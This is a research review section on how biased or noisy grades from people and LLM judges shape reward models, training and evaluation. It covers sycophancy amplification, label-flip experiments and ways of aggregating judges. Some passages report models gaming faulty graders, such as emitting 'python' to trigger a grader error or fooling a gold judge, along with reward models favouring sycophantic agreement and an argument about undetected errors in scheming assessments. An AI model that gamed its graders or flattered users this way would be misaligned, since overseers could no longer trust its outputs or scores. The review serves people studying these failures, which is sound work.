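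Training can also enlarge a small bias. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores and training rewards as sharing a problem, because both can improve while the quality they stand for does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives an example in which raters' shared circumstances increase how often they prefer one of two equally good answers from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits those choices exactly gives the favoured answer a reward 0.12 higher than the other (the natural logarithm of 53/47).

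Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens next. In the idealized form of training on such rewards, a model's new probability of giving an answer is proportional to

original probability × *e*^(optimization pressure × reward)

If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, a reward gap of 0.12 has the following effect.

| Optimization pressure | How often the model gives the favoured answer |
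| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 20 | 92% |

Random errors, by contrast, can shrink the reward gap without reversing it. If raters prefer a measured answer 70% of the time and a random 20% of labels are wrong, the recorded preference is 62%. The reward gap in favour of the measured answer falls from 0.85 to 0.49, and more optimisation pressure can make up for the difference.

Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt with such a belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy became more common on the prompts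 where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. The experiment began with finished reward models, so it shows how a bias in the reward grows but not that biased raters caused it.

They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt grades the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If so, developers face a tradeoff in choosing who grades objective misfit, since the person who wrote the prompt knows the goal best but may also be the most likely to approve a wrong answer.

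### The argument about hard-to-supervise tasks

Bowkis and colleagues argue from five premises that biased supervision could lead to disaster if AI agents take over research on AI alignment, even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next AI system isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective).
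2. The assessment depends on fuzzy tasks for which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely let a dangerous system loose to see whether it misbehaves. They have to judge how much indirect tests reveal, and how to combine results that may share assumptions.
3. Agents that learn from flawed human judgements will make systematic errors, and human reviewers will tend to miss the same errors.
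4. These errors will be harder to find than those in human research. Training favours work that looks right to reviewers, agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes, and agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same ones. Agents may also produce more research than people can review, or use arguments that people can't follow.
5. Trial and error won't correct the assessment in time, because people might discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous system.

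Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must perform these tasks reliably the first time, and that training them directly on human approval won't achieve this. They suggest that developers could instead train agents on easier tasks and rely on the skill carrying over, or break hard tasks into parts that people can judge. Either approach could fail. Nobody can directly check whether a skill has carried over to a task that nobody can grade, and errors can arise when the parts are recombined. For example, ten papers might each suggest that a system is safe while all relying on one unproven theory of how such systems behave. Someone who treats them as independent evidence will be far too confident, even if each paper is correct when judged alone.

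The argument depends heavily on the second premise, which unreliable grades alone don't establish. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing research directions among the hard-to-supervise tasks, and the researchers in TASTE barely agreed about which proposals were best. But if the researchers' errors were independent, averaging enough opinions would remove them, so the argument works only if people share errors. Bowkis and colleagues give historical examples of shared errors, such as nineteenth-century physicists' belief in an aether that carried light waves, but we can't tell from a few famous cases how often alignment researchers make such errors.

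### What happens to models trained on bad grades

Experiments with damaged labels test whether flawed grades lead to flawed behaviour. Reward models tolerate random label errors well. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that they remained fairly accurate when researchers reversed 30% of the labels, though they became less confident. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model scored 0.804 on RewardBench when a quarter of its training labels were arbitrary, 0.757 when half were, and 0.532 when all were. A uniform shift in the rating scale did hardly any harm. Systematic error is therefore not always dangerous in training, because judges who are all equally severe can still rank answers correctly.

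However, a reward model's accuracy may not reflect all the damage from wrong labels. Wu trained two small reward models on versions of HH-RLHF with between 0% and 50% of the labels reversed. Reversing 10% lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the rewards for better and worse answers fell by half once 16% of the labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other.

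Wu then used the smaller type of reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, as expected from labels that contain no information. Yet the reward model's own scores kept rising with the number of answers it could choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady progress. Wu measured quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, so the test can't detect biases that were already in them.

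The effect of labeling errors also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Wu reversed the labels of either the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference or the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. People make more mistakes on close pairs, but even guessing would get half of them right, so reversing every one exaggerates the problem. Some evidence suggests that real labels can be worse than guesses, though. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) improved a reward model by reversing the labels of the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences.

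Errors that a model can learn to exploit provide the clearest support for Bowkis and colleagues. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic graders in training and found that the kind of error mattered more than its frequency. In one study, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. In another, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model learned to trigger this error, and its accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader. Some models tolerate much less random error, and most of the studies used mathematics problems and models from one family, Qwen.

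Errors like the "python" one are easy to spot by reading a few outputs. Bowkis and colleagues worry about errors that reviewers don't spot, and two other studies in the review found errors closer to this kind. In the first, researchers trained a model on a medical rubric with a strong judge. Judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the model's answers from before this training on 78.4% of prompts, so the problem was the rubric and a better judge couldn't fix it. This is close to objective misfit, because the model learned to satisfy the criteria at the expense of the answer. In the second, researchers trained a model against judges that reason before grading. Its outputs also fooled the separate "gold" judge that the researchers used as their standard, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

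These results make the third premise plausible, as well as the fourth premise's claim that training favours work that looks right. They don't show that expert reviewers would miss the errors, because in both studies someone noticed that something had gone wrong. The studies also can't test whether alignment researchers would discover a mistake too late.

### A judge that learned from expert ratings

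There is also evidence that a small number of good grades can correct a judge's systematic errors. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, on expert ratings of critiques from LMCA. The judge gives a digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Its score is the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability it assigns to each.

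On critiques it had not trained on, the fine-tuned judge closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers repeated the experiment with five splits of the data, and the judge improved every time. Most of the gain came from recognizing very weak critiques. In one test set, experts rated some model-written critiques 0.1 or lower. The original model gave 29% of these a score of 0.9 or higher, while the fine-tuned judge gave none of them a score that high.

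The improvement remained when the researchers had the critiques rewritten to test whether the judge had learned only to distrust the style of model-written text. Longer training helped further. On one split of the data, with only 262 critiques to train on, the judge's ranking error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after the usual three passes through the training set, and to 0.053 after twelve.

This weakens any claim that judges can't learn to grade fuzzy work, but it only partly answers Bowkis and colleagues' argument. LMCA's experts agreed fairly well after discussion, so its critiques may be easier to supervise than the tasks in that argument. A judge that learns from experts will also learn any bias they share, and one person supplied most of LMCA's ratings. More importantly, nobody has yet trained a model to score well with this judge. The researchers expect such a model to look for weaknesses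 in the judge, and a judge that is good at rejecting obviously weak critiques may still accept weak ones that are polished.

### Responses and their costs

Averaging several judges' grades can give a worse result than using the best judge alone. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with rewards from different LLM judges, then tested it on HealthBench.

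| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring disputed answers | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted and ignoring disputed answers | 0.364 |

Letting judges talk to each other can make their grades less reliable. Wu told LLM judges that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider. Across 13 models, the median judge changed its verdict 91.4% of the time. Agreement reached this way adds no evidence that the grade is correct.

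If six of ten physicians accept an answer, a majority label records the same "yes" as a unanimous vote. A developer can preserve the spread of ratings by training a judge to predict 0.6 instead. The conceptual reasoning judge used a similar idea with single ratings, by giving partial credit for scores near the expert's. Liu and colleagues' weighting uses the spread within each judge's own rating. A judge that is certain of a 4 gets a weight of 1, while one split evenly between 2 and 4 gets 0.5. Even a poor signal can help if it adjusts a result without deciding it. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a checking tool was right only 25% to 39% of the time when it approved an answer. Using it to weight votes improved training in all 15 comparisons, but using it to discard answers did harm. Keeping the spread usually requires several grades per output, and judges with a shared bias may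 show no spread at all.

**Allowing abstention.** Judges who may decline to choose make fewer forced guesses, but their accuracy then describes only the cases they decided. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared 33 LLM judge set-ups with workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. Llama 3.3 70B gave different scores to only 5.1% of the pairs that the workers had distinguished. It agreed with the worker on 63.1% of the pairs it ranked, which was typical for the group, but its accuracy across all the pairs was 50.7% when each tie counted as half right. Evaluators should therefore report how often a judge decides as well as how often it is right.

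**Sending disputed cases to experts** saves expert time only if the judges' errors differ. Suppose two judges screen the same 1,000 answers, each as accurate as the judge in the flagging example.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disputed answers for an expert to read | 195 | 0 |
| Overconfident answers among them | 24 | 0 |
| Overconfident answers that both judges pass | 8 | 20 |

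If both judges make the same errors, the absence of disputes looks reassuring even though 20 overconfident answers get through. The expert should therefore also read a random sample of answers that both judges passed. This takes a lot of reading when defects are rare, because 100 such answers would contain only about one or two overconfident ones. An expert can still achieve a lot by checking a small number of well-chosen cases. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing if researchers chose the problems carefully, but not if they chose them at random.

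**Keeping only agreed cases.** Suppose two judges each mislabel 20% of pairs independently. Keeping only the 68% of pairs on which they agree cuts the error rate to about 6%. But an evaluator who only wants to know which system wins would get about a third more precision by using each second label on a new pair instead. The pairs that remain are also easier than usual, as with TASTE's filtered pairs, and the filter doesn't remove any bias that both judges share.

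In Liu and colleagues' experiments, dropping disputed answers from training seemed to help, but the evidence is shaky. In a smaller test, the score was 0.314 with nothing dropped, 0.273 when they dropped 2% of answers, 0.330 at 5%, and 0.251 at 14%, which was below the untrained model's 0.266. There is no obvious reason for dropping 2% to hurt and 5% to help, so some of these differences may be chance variation between training runs. On science questions, where they repeated the training five times, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant. They also warn that an answer may be disputed because a single judge has correctly noticed a danger.

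### Averages over many outputs and verdicts on one

Suppose the true quality of answers and a judge's random errors both have a standard deviation of one point, so the judge's reliability is 0.50. About a third of its individual grades are off by more than a point, but the average grade of 1,000 answers is accurate to within about 0.09 points at 95% confidence. For a fixed number of grades, grading more answers once each gives a more precise average than grading fewer answers repeatedly. The average from 3,000 answers with one grade each has half the variance of the average from 1,000 answers with three grades each.

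Averaging grades reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. Lyu and Thompson's workers considered 61.1% of the responses acceptable, while the LLM judges' estimates ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, even though most of these judges ranked responses better than chance. A judge can also get the average score nearly right and the pass rate wrong. One set-up of GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points too high on average on a nine-point scale, but its scores bunched near the pass mark, and it overestimated the share of acceptable responses by 17 percentage points.

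Adjusting the judges' scores to match a sample of human ratings largely removed the average error, but the adjusted scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of that variation is noise, because only one worker rated each response. Even so, the adjusted scores are a poor basis for accepting or rejecting a particular response.

Unreliable grades do less harm to comparisons between systems, because a severe judge lowers both averages, but these comparisons fail when the judge's bias favours one system's style. Training can tolerate a good deal of random error over thousands of examples, but it is the use most vulnerable to shared bias, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

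A verdict on a single important output can't rely on such averaging, so it needs several independent grades. By the Spearman-Brown formula, nine independent judges, each with a reliability of 0.50, would have a combined reliability of 0.90. But according to one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, nine leading LLM judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes, and two independent judges with the same individual reliability would reach just 0.67.
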